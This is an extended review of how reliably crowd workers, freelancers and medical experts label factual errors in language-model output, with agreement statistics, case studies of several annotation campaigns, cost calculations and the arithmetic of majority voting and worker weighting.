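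The comparison is imperfect because the original annotators used different label categories and the 0.07 figure also covers two other collections. The platform may also have changed. Nahum and colleagues disabled copying from the page because earlier research had found crowd workers using language models to do their tasks.

The effects of training and screening are hard to separate. Dziri and colleagues tested, trained, monitored and removed workers, and any of these steps could have produced the 0.75. Either training or screening could also explain the accuracy of long-serving workers in the study by Nahum and colleagues. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train a random half of the workers who passed a test.

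Small annotation units are not enough to make untrained crowd workers reliable. The Turk workers tested by Krishna and colleagues judged one clause at a time and still had a kappa of 0.15, while the workers trained by Dziri and colleagues reached 0.75 on whole replies. Small units may still help trained workers, which would fit the kappas of 0.67 to 0.78 that Cattan and colleagues report for such workers. Nobody seems to have tested untrained crowd workers on question-answer claims.

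Long reference texts cannot explain the 0.07 either, since many of the texts were only a sentence or a short passage. Annotators can also do good work with long texts, as the freelancers did on stories of about 5,000 words. The two students' kappas fell slightly as passages got longer, from 0.89 for 27 words to 0.85 for about 215 words and 0.83 for about 300 words, but the conversations also differed in other ways.

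Length probably matters more when people do only a few items each. The freelancers took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, but 41 seconds over all clauses. Almost all of those Krishna and colleagues questioned thought they needed to read the whole document first. Highlighting the relevant passages made the first few clauses faster to judge but did not improve accuracy. A crowd worker who judges only two clauses has to either read the whole story for very little pay or skip the reading.

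Kappa falls when errors are rare. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts gave the same label 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067 because nearly all of the labels were "correct". The crowd's kappa was almost the same, at 0.07, but for a different reason.

An alternative measure, PABAK, sets chance agreement at one half when there are two labels, however common each label is. It gives 0.85 for these experts and would give 0.21 for the crowd.

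If annotators are right 92% of the time and make independent mistakes, their kappa will be 0.71 when half of the statements are errors, but only 0.16 when 2% are. Rare errors can therefore explain a low kappa, but they cannot explain the crowd's kappa of 0.07, because more than half of the material in that comparison was inconsistent.

### Are crowds unfit for this work?

Krishna and colleagues write that "non-experts are known to be unsuitable for this task" and recommend freelancers or experts who know the subject. Their own test and the SummEval ratings they cite support this view.

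*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares crowd workers and language models with human coders, also offers some support from other kinds of text labelling. Agreement between the models and the coders fell on tasks where the coders agreed less with each other, but the crowd workers' agreement with the coders was lower than the models' throughout. The workers disagreed more on texts that were ambiguous by other measures, which would not happen if they were answering at random.

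Others blame the way researchers use crowds. Nahum and colleagues deliberately studied the least prepared kind of worker and accept that task design and training could make crowds suitable for some work. Dai and colleagues recommend training annotators and removing unqualified ones. Tang and colleagues' results also show that the task matters. Similar workers gave more reliable scores when asked to rank summaries, although agreement on individual summaries remained low.

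The evidence most favourable to crowd workers comes from a task with no reference text. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers recruited through Prolific labelled TikTok content for hate speech. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.47, but an expert who labelled 120 of the items without seeing the workers' answers agreed with the majority label at a kappa of 0.73, and matched the crowd on 96% of the items where it was unanimous. The workers' mistakes must have been fairly independent, so voting removed many of them. Voting could not do the same for the crowd studied by Nahum and colleagues, because those workers mostly erred in the same direction, by accepting too much. The tasks also differ in that recognising hate speech depends on a reader's own sense of the language, whereas checking a summary requires patient comparison with another text.

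The second position fits the evidence better, because trained Turk workers have repeatedly reached levels of agreement that untrained ones have not. But much of the first position still holds. Dziri and colleagues had four workers left after testing and feedback, and Roit and colleagues had earlier kept 11 of 30 trainees. Workers selected and trained this way are more like the two linguistics students than ordinary Turk workers. A fair test of their accuracy would have trained workers and experts label the same items, with a separate group deciding the correct answers without knowing who gave which label.

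## False alarms and missed errors in working annotation campaigns

Annotators who check a model's ordinary output can flag correct statements or accept wrong ones. Crowd workers who checked hotel summaries for the travel site trivago often flagged correct statements. Doctors and others who checked chatbots' medical answers erred mostly by accepting wrong ones.

### False alarms about hotels

A trivago "highlight" is a short selling point that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews, such as a tip to shop at the mall next door. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowd workers to compare 496 highlights with the hotels' descriptions. The workers were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, all with approval rates above 90%. The researchers ran three pilot studies first and offered a bonus to workers who passed two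 attention checks. They gave the workers written definitions with examples, but apparently no practice round with feedback.

Each worker judged eight highlights and the two checks, and two workers judged each highlight. Workers marked the faulty words and labelled them as non-checkable (absent from the description), misleading (taken out of context) or incorrect (in conflict with the description).

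One of the checks described a hotel in Dubai with views of the Hudson River and Liberty Island. Only 24% of the workers, or about 30 people, passed both checks. If the checks were equally hard and workers failed them independently, about half of the workers passed each one. An earlier campaign on similar highlights asked only for a label on the whole highlight and used a single check. About two thirds of its judgements came from people who passed, so the more demanding task may have led some workers to read less carefully.

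Experts at the company then reviewed 60 of the marked spans, 20 for each label, and estimated how much harm each error could do.

| Experts' verdict | Spans |
|---|---|
| No error | 32 |
| Error that clients are unlikely to complain about | 13 |
| Error that clients might complain about | 13 |
| Error likely to lead to a claim for compensation or damage the company's reputation | 2 |

Slightly over half of the marks were therefore false alarms, and only a quarter pointed to anything a client might complain about. With 60 spans, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The sample also gives "incorrect" the same weight as the other two labels, although workers used it much less often.

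Workers marked errors in 42% of the highlights. If more than half of their marks were mistaken, the real figure could be closer to 20%. It could also be higher than 20%, because the experts reviewed only text that workers had marked. Workers who overlooked text that placed the Hudson River in Dubai probably overlooked other errors too.

### Did long descriptions cause the false alarms?

Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that the length of the descriptions caused the false alarms. When workers could not quickly find a detail in the description, they marked it as an error, even though the researchers had encouraged them to use the browser's search function.

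This is plausible because rejecting a detail takes more work than accepting it. A worker can accept a swimming pool after finding one sentence that mentions it, but has to read the whole description to establish that it never mentions one. A worker who gives up halfway without finding support can easily conclude that there is none. A search function helps with "pool" but not with a highlight that rephrases the description.

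The evidence for this account is thin, though. The researchers ran separate campaigns for shorter and longer descriptions, and the experts found the problem worse with the longer ones, but the paper gives no separate figures. Two other results don't fit the account well. When two workers judged the same highlight, their marks overlapped slightly more for long descriptions (an F1 of 0.34) than for short ones (0.28). Workers also made a similar number of marks on long descriptions (330) and short ones (305). If the two campaigns were about the same size, workers were not much more inclined to mark a detail when the description was long.

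The instructions may have caused some of the false alarms. Highlights are advertising, so the researchers did not count phrases like "a local gem" as errors. But under the definition of "non-checkable", the missing information could be subjective, "such as quietness", so a worker could reasonably conclude that an unsupported compliment was an error. The definition of "misleading" left even more to personal judgement, since workers had to decide whether an attraction 10 km away counts as close.

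The bonus could have had a similar effect, because a worker who marks too much will presumably still catch the Hudson River error. Including a check with a highlight that contains no errors, which workers pass by marking nothing, would have discouraged marking too much.

The Mechanical Turk workers studied by Nahum and colleagues made the opposite mistake and accepted too much. They rejected about 31% of texts, when about 63% were faulty. The hotel workers found fault with 42% of highlights, when perhaps 20% were faulty. The two crowds may still have behaved similarly, because people who aren't sure what they are looking for may reject roughly a third of whatever they see, however much of it is faulty.

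Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with longer inputs and potentially subjective judgements. Their campaign is good evidence against using workers with this little preparation, but weaker evidence about trained workers. Trained workers reached a kappa of 0.78 when Cattan and colleagues had them check biographies against Wikipedia pages.

### Missed errors in medical answers

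Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested people with different amounts of medical knowledge on 541 chatbot answers to questions that a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis or children's infections. For 140 of the answers, the researchers had prompted the model to include a factual error. Annotators had no reference text, so they had to judge whether statements were true.

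Software split each answer into sections at the line breaks. The first-pass annotators were six AI researchers, six students training for medical professions and eight medical experts, none of them crowd workers. They rated the whole answer, then went through it section by section. In 1,741 sections, at least two annotators agreed that there was a claim to check.

Pairs of annotators agreed about errors 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.15, because nearly all of the agreement was on sections that neither person had marked. When one annotator marked an error, a second annotator of the same section also marked one 23% of the time. Only six sections were marked by every annotator.

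Low agreement doesn't show whether the people who marked errors were seeing things or the others were missing them. To find out, Cecil and Freedman had GPT-5 judge the sections too, and collected 834 that looked suspicious:

- 402 on which the first-pass annotators disagreed with one another
- 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged
- 35 where the model should have inserted an error but nobody had found one
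- 8 that annotators had marked and GPT-5 had passed

Two new groups, both recruited through Prolific, adjudicated these sections. The first was 21 medical experts whom Prolific had verified as general practitioners. They judged each section from what they already knew, then read the comments from the annotators or GPT-5 and could change their judgement. The second was 156 people who had passed Prolific's fact-checking test. They had to find a trustworthy web page and judge the section against it. The medical experts found an error in 692 of the 834 sections, and the fact-checkers found one in 596.

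Measured against the medical experts' decisions, 87% of a first-pass annotator's marks were right, but the annotator found only 21% of the errors, so most of the disagreement came from missed errors. Slightly less than half of the hotel workers' marks were right.

Missed errors also distort tests of automatic detectors. If Cecil and Freedman had kept only the sections on which the first-pass annotators agreed, their collection would have contained six errors. Only 2% of the sections that GPT-5 flagged counted as errors under those labels, compared with 90% under the medical experts' decisions. A developer who relied on the first-pass labels would have rejected GPT-5 for raising too many false alarms.

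### Why the medical experts came last

All three groups missed most of the errors, and the people with the most medical knowledge missed the most.

| First-pass group | People | Sections judged | Recall, medical adjudication | Recall, fact-checkers | Precision, medical adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 6 | 744 | 37% | 35% | 90% |
| Students in medical training | 6 | 1,695 | 22% | 23% | 89% |
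| Medical experts | 8 | 1,514 | 12% | 11% | 80% |

Cecil and Freedman suggest that the experts relied on what they already knew. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the experts could skip this step. Someone who has just read a hospital's page on cystic fibrosis is more likely to notice that a chatbot gave a wrong number than someone who remembers the subject only in general terms.

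An anecdote from another project fits this explanation. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) describe having a physician write reference answers to medical questions. When they asked which sources he would cite if he had to, he replied "med school". Doctors learn to reach a diagnosis quickly from memory, which is useful in a clinic but not ideal for checking details in someone else's text.

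The groups also judged different sections. Most of the answers went out in shuffled order, people worked through them over several months, and nobody balanced the groups. The AI researchers covered only half as many sections as the experts, and theirs may have contained more obvious errors. The 95% intervals for the three recall figures don't overlap (29% to 44%, 19% to 26% and 9% to 14%), but they allow only for chance in the choice of answers. Each group had only six to eight people, so one or two who were unusually careful or careless could explain much of the difference.

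The instructions could also have lowered the experts' recall. First-pass annotators were to label a section correct if it was accurate enough to share with the patient or caregiver who had asked, so a doctor following that rule could pass a section with a small error. But the adjudicators also counted errors that they considered "too minor to matter", and these made up nearly half of the errors they found.

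References caused a similar mismatch. First-pass annotators did not have to verify the studies and organisations a chatbot cited, but the medical adjudicators' instructions listed non-existent publications as an example of a minor error. People who were already searching the web would have come across bad references more often. Among the comments the adjudicators categorised, 29% of those from AI researchers concerned citations, compared with 21% of those from the medical experts.

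These mismatches can't explain most of the missed errors. About 21% of the sections with a confirmed error had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information, neither of which first-pass annotators had to mark. If the annotators had found none of these errors and the two categories never overlapped, leaving them out would raise average recall from 21% to about 37%. Even on these generous assumptions, a typical annotator missed more than 60% of the remaining errors.

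The ranking is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers make better medical annotators than doctors, but stronger evidence that medical knowledge does not make up for a quick reading. If searching for a source helped, the simplest remedy is to require the doctors to do it too.

### How far to trust the adjudicators

The recall figures depend on the adjudicators being right, and Cecil and Freedman gave them reasons to find errors by showing them only sections under suspicion and telling them in the first question that some reviewers had noticed issues. Because the adjudicators saw no sections that everyone else had accepted, nobody knows how often they would have found fault with such text.

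Before reading the comments, the medical experts found an error 65% of the time, found none 22% of the time, and wanted to do more research 12% of the time. After reading them, they found an error 85% of the time. But they gave this second verdict "assuming the comments are correct", so the 20-point increase partly measures how serious the alleged errors would be if they existed.

Sometimes the comment was right. One chatbot answer listed both ulcerative colitis and Crohn's disease as causes of greasy stools. GPT-5 flagged this because ulcerative colitis affects only the colon, where the body doesn't absorb fat. The adjudicating doctor had found no error at first, but after reading the comment called it a major one and wrote "I was initially wrong". The doctor evidently knew enough to recognise the mistake but needed the comment to notice it.

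If the researchers had counted only the errors that the doctors found before reading the comments, the total would have been about a quarter smaller, and first-pass recall would still have been less than 30%. The 65% isn't entirely independent of the comments either, since adjudicators could go back and change their first answer.

The adjudicators also disagreed with each other. Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections and gave the same verdict on 81% of them, with an alpha of 0.05. The alpha is low partly because they called almost everything an error, but they also rarely agreed on which sections to accept. Of the 24 sections that at least one expert accepted, both accepted only two. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Cecil and Freedman sensibly treat the adjudicators' decisions as another opinion rather than as final.

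The recall figures could also be too high. The adjudicators did not review sections that every annotator and GPT-5 had passed, unless a model was supposed to have inserted an error there. Any other error that they all missed still counts as a correct statement.

A smaller test on someone else's data gave a similar result. MedExpert is a collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young people's mental health, in which specialists had marked the errors. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the specialists had passed, and Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudicators found an error in 51 of them (78%). Some were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, but others could do harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal afterwards.

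The adjudicators also reviewed 59 sections in which the specialists had marked an error and GPT-5 had not, and agreed with the specialists on only 32. Some of these disagreements must come from different definitions, and Cecil and Freedman warn against reading the exercise as an audit of MedExpert. But the results suggest that a single specialist's label of "error" or "no error" is less certain than it looks.

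### Errors missing from published labels

People miss errors in summaries even when a short news article contains everything they need to check them. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found this when they built a dataset that marks where hallucinations occur, using an older dataset called DeFacto. DeFacto's annotators had explained in their own words why a summary did not match its article. The new dataset needed a complete list of errors for each summary, and only about a quarter of the explanations could be used unchanged.

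Many of the explanations left out errors. In one article, a 46-year-old from Teesside beat a younger opponent to become world champion. The summary named the organisation behind the title and called the opponent Australian, but neither detail was in the article. The annotator's explanation mentioned the title and ended with "etc.", so it didn't record the added nationality.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues rewrote the explanations by hand as separate errors. They then had a language model suggest as many further errors as it could, and reviewed each suggestion themselves. This raised the total from 1,627 errors to 2,131. They also checked 500 summaries that DeFacto's annotators had labelled consistent, and found errors in 128 of them. The true number of omissions is probably higher, since the people and the model may have missed some of the same errors.

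The omissions don't necessarily mean that DeFacto's annotators were careless. The dataset was meant to show how feedback can help improve a summary, and one good correction is useful for that even if the annotator missed two other errors. The labels became a problem only when other researchers wanted to use them to test detectors, because a detector loses points for finding an error that the annotators didn't record.

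Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAGTruth* to test hallucination detectors, and they took more care over their annotators than most. They hired them through a professional vendor, and all were proficient in English and had a degree in English, communications or a related field. The annotators marked hallucinated spans in nearly 18,000 answers, summaries and business descriptions from six models. Two people labelled each response independently, and a third reviewed it if their labels differed considerably.

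The researchers also made the task easier. They chose only questions about daily life and kept three retrieved passages for each, about 240 words in total. They put all six models' responses to the same material on one page, so annotators had to read the source only once.

Annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, before correcting for chance. Since 43% of the responses contained a hallucination, chance agreement on whole responses was probably about 51%. That implies a kappa of about 0.83, higher than that of any crowd discussed so far. Lower agreement on spans is unsurprising, since people who agree that a response contains an error can still disagree about which words to mark.

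Later reviewers found many errors that RAGTruth's annotators had not marked. In one re-annotation of 408 responses, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, reviewed 2,675 responses. A language model's judgements differed from the original labels on 1,546 of these, and two of the researchers examined each one. The revised labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the originals.

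The tenfold increase on the smaller set is a poor measure of what the vendor's annotators missed. Those 408 responses were unusual, starting with about 0.2 marked spans each, compared with 0.8 in the whole collection. The reviewers may also have divided long errors into several spans or applied a stricter standard. The factor of 1.68 is probably more representative, although Yu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they were developing a detector that finds more errors than its rivals, and such a detector looks better when the labels contain more errors.

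Even so, the original annotators clearly missed a lot, and their agreement did not reveal this. In one of RAGTruth's own examples, the recipe says to stir in onions, but the model wrote "cooked onions". Two annotators could easily both miss the extra word and still agree.

### What training or simpler claims could fix

Some of these failures had little to do with expertise. Recognizing that the Hudson River isn't in Dubai, for example, takes no knowledge of hotels. A qualification test would have excluded many of the workers who missed that error, and practice with feedback could have shown the others which compliments to ignore. Results from trained Mechanical Turk workers in earlier studies suggest that this would help a good deal.

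Shorter sources should help too, but perhaps less than researchers expect. Chen and colleagues think their trained annotators were right only 77% of the time because the documents were long, but they don't report whether people did worse on the longer ones. Their automatic detectors had F1 scores 0.09 to 0.23 lower on documents over 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000. Those scores depend on the human labels, though, so some of the drop could come from people making more mistakes on the long documents.

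RAGTruth shows that labels can be incomplete even when passages are short. The freelancers hired by Krishna and colleagues did good work with long sources, but long sources probably hurt annotation quality more when annotators have to read a new one for every item, as the hotel workers did.

Simpler claims address a different problem, which is that annotators can miss a small error in a long and mostly correct text. Most of the longer answers that Cecil and Freedman's annotators had rated fully accurate as a whole contained at least one section with an error. A single section often made many claims. One piece of dietary advice for a girl with cystic fibrosis covered calorie needs, several branded drinks and a list of vitamins. A first-pass annotator could give all of this a single label, but a list of simple questions would have required a separate decision on whether Glucerna, one of the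 drinks, is a product for people with cystic fibrosis. A non-expert can find out in a minute that it is marketed to people with diabetes.

The same list would help the hotel workers less. A highlight is already a single sentence, and the hard part is finding the matching words in the description. Splitting the sentence into four claims could mean four searches instead of one. A worker who marks whatever they can't find would then have four chances to raise a false alarm.

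Annotators can sometimes make up for missing knowledge by looking things up. The fact-checker who reviewed the claim about greasy stools had to research it first, and found a hospital page that listed Crohn's disease among the causes but not ulcerative colitis. The fact-checker then reached the same verdict as the doctor. This works when a reliable source covers the exact point and the annotator knows what to search for.

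Searching for sources works less well when they don't mention the claim. A chatbot stated that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause lasting fatigue and dizziness. The fact-checker found no mention of this on the websites of major hospitals and judged it a fabrication, but the doctor considered it a genuine complication in some patients. The fact-checker reasoned like an annotator who marks a swimming pool as an error because the hotel's description doesn't mention one. That reasoning is sound when the annotator has read the whole reference text, but when the reference is all of medicine, failing to find a claim is much weaker evidence that it is false.

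A fact-checker's sources can also conflict with a doctor's experience. The advice for the girl with cystic fibrosis put her calorie needs at two to three times the normal amount. The fact-checker found a children's hospital document that recommended 30% to 50% more than other teenagers need, but the doctor thought many children with the disease do need two or three times as much. Both labelled the section as an error, the fact-checker partly because of the calorie figure and the doctor because of other mistakes, so their labels agree even though they disagreed about the section's most important number. Labelling the calorie claim separately would have exposed the disagreement, but more training or a simpler question would not have settled it.

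For cases like these, annotators need a way to say they can't tell. The fact-checkers wanted to do research before judging 35% of the time, and the medical experts 12%, although their first-pass colleagues had no such option for a single section. Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed 181 examples, about 11% of their collection, because they could not decide whether a suggested error was real. Removing them is reasonable for a benchmark, but it makes the remaining examples easier than those found in practice. A hospital or travel site must instead find someone who can resolve its doubtful statements, or leave them out of the text.

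## What annotation costs, and how far more workers can replace skill

A project with a fixed budget can usually buy a few judgements from skilled people or many from unskilled ones. Published prices suggest that using unskilled workers saves less money than hourly rates imply, because crowd work needs repeated judgements, training and checking. Extra votes also correct only some kinds of mistake.

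### The price of a judgement

The cost of annotating one text is roughly

$$\text{cost} = \text{units} \times \text{judgements per unit} \times \text{pay per judgement} + \text{overheads}$$

The unit of annotation may be a claim, a sentence or the whole text. Overheads include platform fees, training, review of the work, and payment for unusable work. Few studies report all of these, so anyone comparing prices has to calculate them from published totals.

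Cattan and colleagues paid each worker $1.50 for a pair of news summaries, $3.00 for a pair of biographies and $2.50 for one answer from a search engine. Dividing by the number of question-answer claims gives these calculated prices:

| Text | Claims per text | Pay per judgement | Pay per text, three workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summary | 9.4 | 8.0 cents | $2.25 |
| Biography | 30.8 | 4.9 cents | $4.50 |
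| Search answer | 31.6 | 7.9 cents | $7.50 |

By the same calculation, pay for the whole collection came to about $636, or just under 7 cents for each of 9,294 judgements.

Overheads could easily exceed that. Removing badly formed claims took under an hour per 500 claims, or at most about six hours in total, which would cost $120 at an assumed $20 an hour. Training is probably the larger item. In earlier use, the training procedure that Cattan and colleagues followed took about two hours of each trainee's time and half an hour of a trainer's. At an assumed $15 an hour for trainees and $40 for trainers, training 30 people this way would cost $1,500. That adds 16 cents to each judgement if spread over 9,294 judgements, more than twice the pay for the judgement itself, but only 1.5 cents if spread over 100,000. Training is therefore expensive for a single small study, but the cost per judgement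 becomes small if a team keeps using the same workers.

Most of the remaining variation in price comes from reading time. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, six Prolific workers made about 8,150 judgements of TikTok comments in 26 paid hours, or one every 11 or 12 seconds. The workers earned £234 and the platform charged another £78, for a total of about 5 cents per judgement. The median comment was 14 words long, and the workers had no reference text to consult.

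Checking a text against a source takes longer, but an annotator who judges many claims against the same source reads it only once. A worker for Cattan and colleagues read one news article and then judged about 19 claims from two summaries of it. The price of 8 cents depends on this arrangement, because a project that sent each claim to a different worker would pay for about 19 readings of the article.

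Niu and colleagues saved reading time in the same way when they put six models' responses on one page. Based on the average lengths they report, an annotator had to read about 1,170 words per page, compared with about 3,070 if the six responses had been judged separately with the source repeated each time.

### Paying for unusable work

Nahum and colleagues spent $572 on 1,200 accepted judgements from Mechanical Turk, including two small pilots. That is 48 cents per judgement, or $1.43 for a text with three labels. An accepted judgement took three minutes on average. The researchers also rejected 1,163 submissions, which took about one minute 40 seconds each, based on the published averages.

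The $572 does not include the time the researchers spent reading all 2,363 submissions, over about five rounds of rejecting and reposting. If each submission took 30 seconds to review and the researchers' time cost $40 an hour, the review would have cost about $790, more than the annotation. This would raise the price of a text with three labels to about $3.40. The workers agreed on these labels barely more than chance would predict.

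The hotel campaign run by Schmidtová and colleagues cost almost £800, including three pilots, for 992 judgements of a highlight against a description, or about 81p each. Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, so each judgement from a worker who passed cost roughly £3.40.

Paying workers who failed the checks sharply raised the effective wage. Everyone earned £8 an hour, and those who passed received another £4.60. If all workers took equally long, each hour of work from someone who passed cost about £38 in wages, or around $50, twice the $25 an hour that Niu and colleagues paid annotators with relevant degrees.

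An earlier study, *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020), tied pay to quality much more tightly. Workers earned 15 cents per summary, plus a bonus of 85 cents if they passed every check. The checks covered the time taken, two control sentences with known answers, and a short explanation for each decision. If only 24% had passed, a usable judgement would have cost about $1.48, compared with $4.17 if everyone had earned the full dollar.

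The saving comes from paying less to people who fail, including some who tried. A careful worker who misreads one control sentence would earn 15 cents for several minutes' work. Schmidtová and colleagues paid the base rate regardless of quality, and set the bonus so that workers who passed earned the UK living wage. A short paid test before the main task avoids much of the conflict between saving money and paying fairly, because the project then spends only the cost of the test on people who fail it.

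### What experts charge

Min and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork at $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies against Wikipedia. Each biography cost $4 to check, which pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work at those rates. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 atomic claims, depending on the model that wrote them, so each claim cost about 10 to 15 cents to check.

These biographies belong to the same collection as the ones Cattan and colleagues used, so the costs can be compared unusually closely. A trained crowd worker's judgement cost about 5 cents, less than half as much as a freelancer's. But Cattan and colleagues used three workers per claim, while Min and colleagues used a second freelancer on only a tenth of the data. Annotating a biography therefore cost $4.50 with crowd workers, excluding the cost of training them, and $4 with freelancers.

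Agreement was good in both projects. Pairs of freelancers gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of claims, which implies kappas of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, and the crowd's kappa was 0.78. The comparison is still limited because the freelancers worked with ordinary atomic claims and had a third label, "irrelevant", and nobody has checked both sets of labels against the same correct answers.

A medical study comes closer to comparing experts and lay people on equal terms. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write faulty answers to health questions from patients and the public. Some answers contradicted medical facts, some contradicted themselves, and others failed to address the question. About a quarter of the benchmark's answers had no planted fault.

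The researchers then recruited two groups of 30 people in the UK through Prolific. One group had at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, and the other had no medical background. Each person judged 50 answers in about two hours, and three people from each group judged each answer. The medically trained group earned $18 an hour, so each judgement cost 72 cents and three judgements of an answer cost $2.16.

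| Source of the questions | Accuracy, medically trained | Accuracy, lay |
|---|---|---|
| HealthQA (written by medical experts) | 81% | 67% |
| LiveQA (long questions from the public) | 59% | 51% |
| MedicationQA (questions about drugs) | 73% | 58% |

Accuracy, weighted by set size, was about 76% for the trained group and 62% for the lay group. Both groups used the same annotation platform, where the instructions listed pay of $36 for the two hours. If the lay group also earned this, the trained group's more accurate labels cost no more than the lay group's.

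Accuracy is a poor measure here, because labelling every answer faulty would have scored about 74%. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faulty and sound answers, compares the groups more fairly, at 0.70 and 0.57. Agarwal and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the benchmark. With this mix of answers, that would require about 93% of the labels to match, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 76%. The gap between the two groups is probably real, but how well either group performed is uncertain.

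The trained group was also cheap by current standards. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train and evaluate AI models, claimed an average rate of $86 an hour. Mercor's undated posting *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour to people who have a degree and some experience or are in postgraduate study. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

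Rates for similar qualifications also differ widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks pay advertised on job boards, found that in early December 2026 rates for work in law, medicine and finance ran from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

At the pace that Agarwal and colleagues expected, 2.4 minutes per answer, these rates would give the following prices:

| Annotator | Hourly rate | One judgement (calculated) |
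|---|---|---|
| Medically trained Prolific worker, 2024 | $18 | $0.72 |
| Generalist with a degree | $50 to $60 | $2.00 to $2.40 |
| Average Mercor contractor | $86 | $3.44 |
| Law, medicine or finance, by platform | $24 to $300 | $0.96 to $12.00 |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | $16.00 |

The newer rates come mostly from advertisements and cover many kinds of work, such as writing difficult questions for models. A project that needs only a yes or no on each claim might pay less. But rates for "expert" work vary at least twentyfold, so saying in general that crowds are cheaper than experts means little.

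None of these projects paid both crowd workers and experts to label the same texts to the same measured accuracy. Without such a study, the best available approach is to calculate how many crowd judgements would match the accuracy of one expert judgement.

### How many votes match one skilled judgement?

Suppose three workers judge a claim independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

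$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Krishna and colleagues tested untrained Mechanical Turk workers, who were right 62% of the time. With *p* = 0.62, the formula gives a majority vote of three such workers an accuracy of 0.238 + 0.438, or about 68%. The same method applies to larger panels.

| Accuracy of one worker | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine | Workers needed for about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
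| 62% | 68% | 72% | 77% | 27 |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% | 9 |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% | 3 |

The freelancers in the same test were right 90% of the time, so it would take about 27 of the Turk workers to match one freelancer. Even at 5 cents each, their 27 votes would cost $1.35, roughly ten times what Min and colleagues paid a freelancer per claim.

In the table, raising individual accuracy from 62% to 80% reduces the panel from 27 people to three. If training achieved this, it would save $1.20 per claim at 5 cents per judgement, and a $1,500 training programme would pay for itself after 1,250 claims. An improvement of that size is an assumption, since no study has measured accuracy before and after training on this task.

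All of these figures assume that workers make mistakes independently. They usually don't, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose workers are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the claims, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where a sentence uses familiar words to state something false. Their average accuracy is 62%. A majority of three is right 67% of the time, almost the same as if their mistakes were independent. But a majority of 27 is right only 79% of the time, and no panel can do better than 80%, because larger panels are more likely to reach the wrong verdict on the difficult claims.

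Crowd workers can agree unanimously and still often be wrong. In Nahum and colleagues' data, 37.9% of the texts that all three workers called consistent were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. A fourth and fifth worker from the same pool would probably have missed many of these inconsistencies too.

Voting also doesn't help with claims that have no clear answer. Min and colleagues examined cases where two freelancers had disagreed and judged about 70% to be open to debate and 21% to be annotation mistakes. One debatable claim was that the actor Chadwick Boseman, who produced a single music video, was a producer. A larger panel would show how many people accept such a claim, but it wouldn't make the majority's answer correct.

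### Giving better workers more weight

A project that knows how reliable each worker is can do better than a simple majority vote, which counts all workers equally. Suppose one worker who is right 90% of the time marks a claim as unsupported, and three workers who are each right 62% of the time accept it. A majority vote would accept the claim. But the first worker's mark favours an error by 9 to 1 (0.90 / 0.10), while each of the other votes favours a sound claim by about 1.63 to 1 (0.62 / 0.38), or 4.3 to 1 for the three together. If errors and sound claims are equally common, the odds of an error are 9 to 4.3, a probability of about 67%.

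The difficulty is that nobody knows the reliabilities in advance. The Dawid–Skene model, which Chen and colleagues used on TRIVIA+, estimates them from the labels themselves:

1. It starts with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote.
2. It compares each worker with those labels and estimates how often the worker marks real errors and how often the worker marks sound claims.
3. It recalculates the probability that each claim is an error, giving more weight to the workers who did well in the second step.
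4. It repeats the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Estimating two rates for each worker is useful because workers make different kinds of mistakes. A worker who marks nearly everything as an error catches most of the real ones, but the model gives those marks little weight. When the same worker occasionally accepts a claim, that judgement may be highly informative.

The method needs many judgements per worker and several workers per claim. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used the model to produce soft labels from the judgements of six people, who gave more than 1,300 each on average. Workers in the hotel study judged eight highlights each. Even if the correct answers were known, a worker who got six of the eight right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 35% to 97%. Each highlight also had only two workers, so when they disagreed, the method had no majority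 to start from.

A larger weakness is that the model, like the vote arithmetic, assumes that workers make mistakes independently. It can therefore underrate the one person who notices an error that the others miss, and more rounds of calculation make this worse. Including some claims that experts have already labelled gives the model a standard that doesn't come from the crowd, provided those claims cover the kinds of error that workers tend to miss.

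### How label errors distort a measured rate

Many projects don't need the correct label for every claim. They want to know how often a model produces unsupported content. It is tempting to assume that annotators' mistakes cancel out, but they seldom do, because false alarms and missed errors come from groups of very different sizes. The measured rate is

$$\text{measured} = \text{recall} \times \text{true} + \text{false alarms} \times (1 - \text{true})$$

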